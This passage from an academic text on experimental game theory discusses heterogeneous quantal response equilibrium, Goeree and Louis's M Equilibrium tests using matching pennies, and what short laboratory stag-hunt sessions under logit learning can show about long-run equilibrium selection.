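Their model has several other parameters, including how quickly people discount old experience and how much weight they give to payoffs they could have earned, so segments may differ without differing in β. The evidence for unequal rationality in coordination games is therefore thinner than the theory would need. To predict whether a spread of β would destroy a stag equilibrium, one would want the distribution of β in an actual stag hunt, estimated from many choices by each person. A single fitted value can't replace that distribution, because it is biased downwards when people differ.

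Heterogeneous quantal response equilibrium also assumes that people have correct beliefs about what others will do. Goeree and Louis (2018), in *M Equilibrium*, tested this assumption directly with five versions of matching pennies, a game in which one player wants to match and the other wants to mismatch. Nash equilibrium, several forms of quantal response equilibrium and models of limited reasoning depth all predict the same behaviour in all five, but choices differed substantially between versions. People disagreed about what others would do, and their beliefs did not match actual choices.

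Goeree and Louis replace exact predictions with two conditions on rankings. People must choose an action more often the more they expect it to pay, and the actions they expect to pay more must actually pay more, given how people play. In the running example, a stag share satisfies both conditions if it is above two thirds and everyone expects it to be above two thirds, or if it is below one half and everyone expects it to be below two thirds.

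The theory therefore allows people to be wrong about the numbers as long as they are right about which action is better. This makes its predictions vague. In the running game, it rules out only shares between one half and two thirds, which logit equilibrium also excludes. Its predictions are more precise in larger games, because the set of allowed choices shrinks quickly as players and actions are added.

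These results are a problem for logit equilibrium as a prediction of what strangers do when they first meet, but less of a problem for logit learning. Someone who has just seen that 14 of 20 people hunted stag can respond to that count without working out what players with different values of β would do. The results are still a reason for caution about the first round, when there is no count and people's guesses may be far apart.

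### What can a short session show about the long run?

Lim and Neary point out that no experiment can test a theory about infinite time. The amount of noise in people's choices determines what an experiment can test. At the fitted β of 0.052 per point, the sixteen-game version of the running game is equivalent to β = 1.3 in the original payoffs, well below the critical value of 3.11. At that level, a group has only one outcome to settle on and gets close to it within 15 rounds, so the 10 per cent hunting stag at the end is a reasonable estimate of the long-run share in that setting.

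When β is high enough for two equilibria, the outcome of a short session mostly reflects where the group started, because a group can take hundreds of revisions per person, or far more, to leave either equilibrium. A laboratory group still hunting stag after 75 rounds would therefore not be evidence against the prediction that the group will eventually switch to hare.

Groups in the laboratory do move between equilibria when noise is high enough. In Lim and Neary's sessions, groups of 20 crossed from one basin of attraction to another between 5 and 27 times in 200 rounds. Researchers can use these crossings to compare how hard each equilibrium is to leave, which is what the theory of long-run selection is about.

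However, errors became rarer as those sessions went on. If this continues, a group may stop switching between equilibria before the long-run shares describe its behavior well. The formulas for those shares assume that β stays fixed. If β rises quickly, a group could stay permanently at whichever equilibrium it occupied when the errors stopped, even if that is the one that is easier to leave.

Small groups would give the clearest test. Under logit learning, four hunters with β = 1 in the running game would all hunt hare 46 per cent of the time and all hunt stag 6 per cent of the time, and a few hundred rounds would be enough to check this. But four people who keep meeting have good reason to think ahead. Hunting stag at a loss now may persuade the other three to join in later rounds, which logit learners never consider. An experimenter can discourage such plans by using larger groups and changing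 partners, but then the group takes much longer to move between equilibria.
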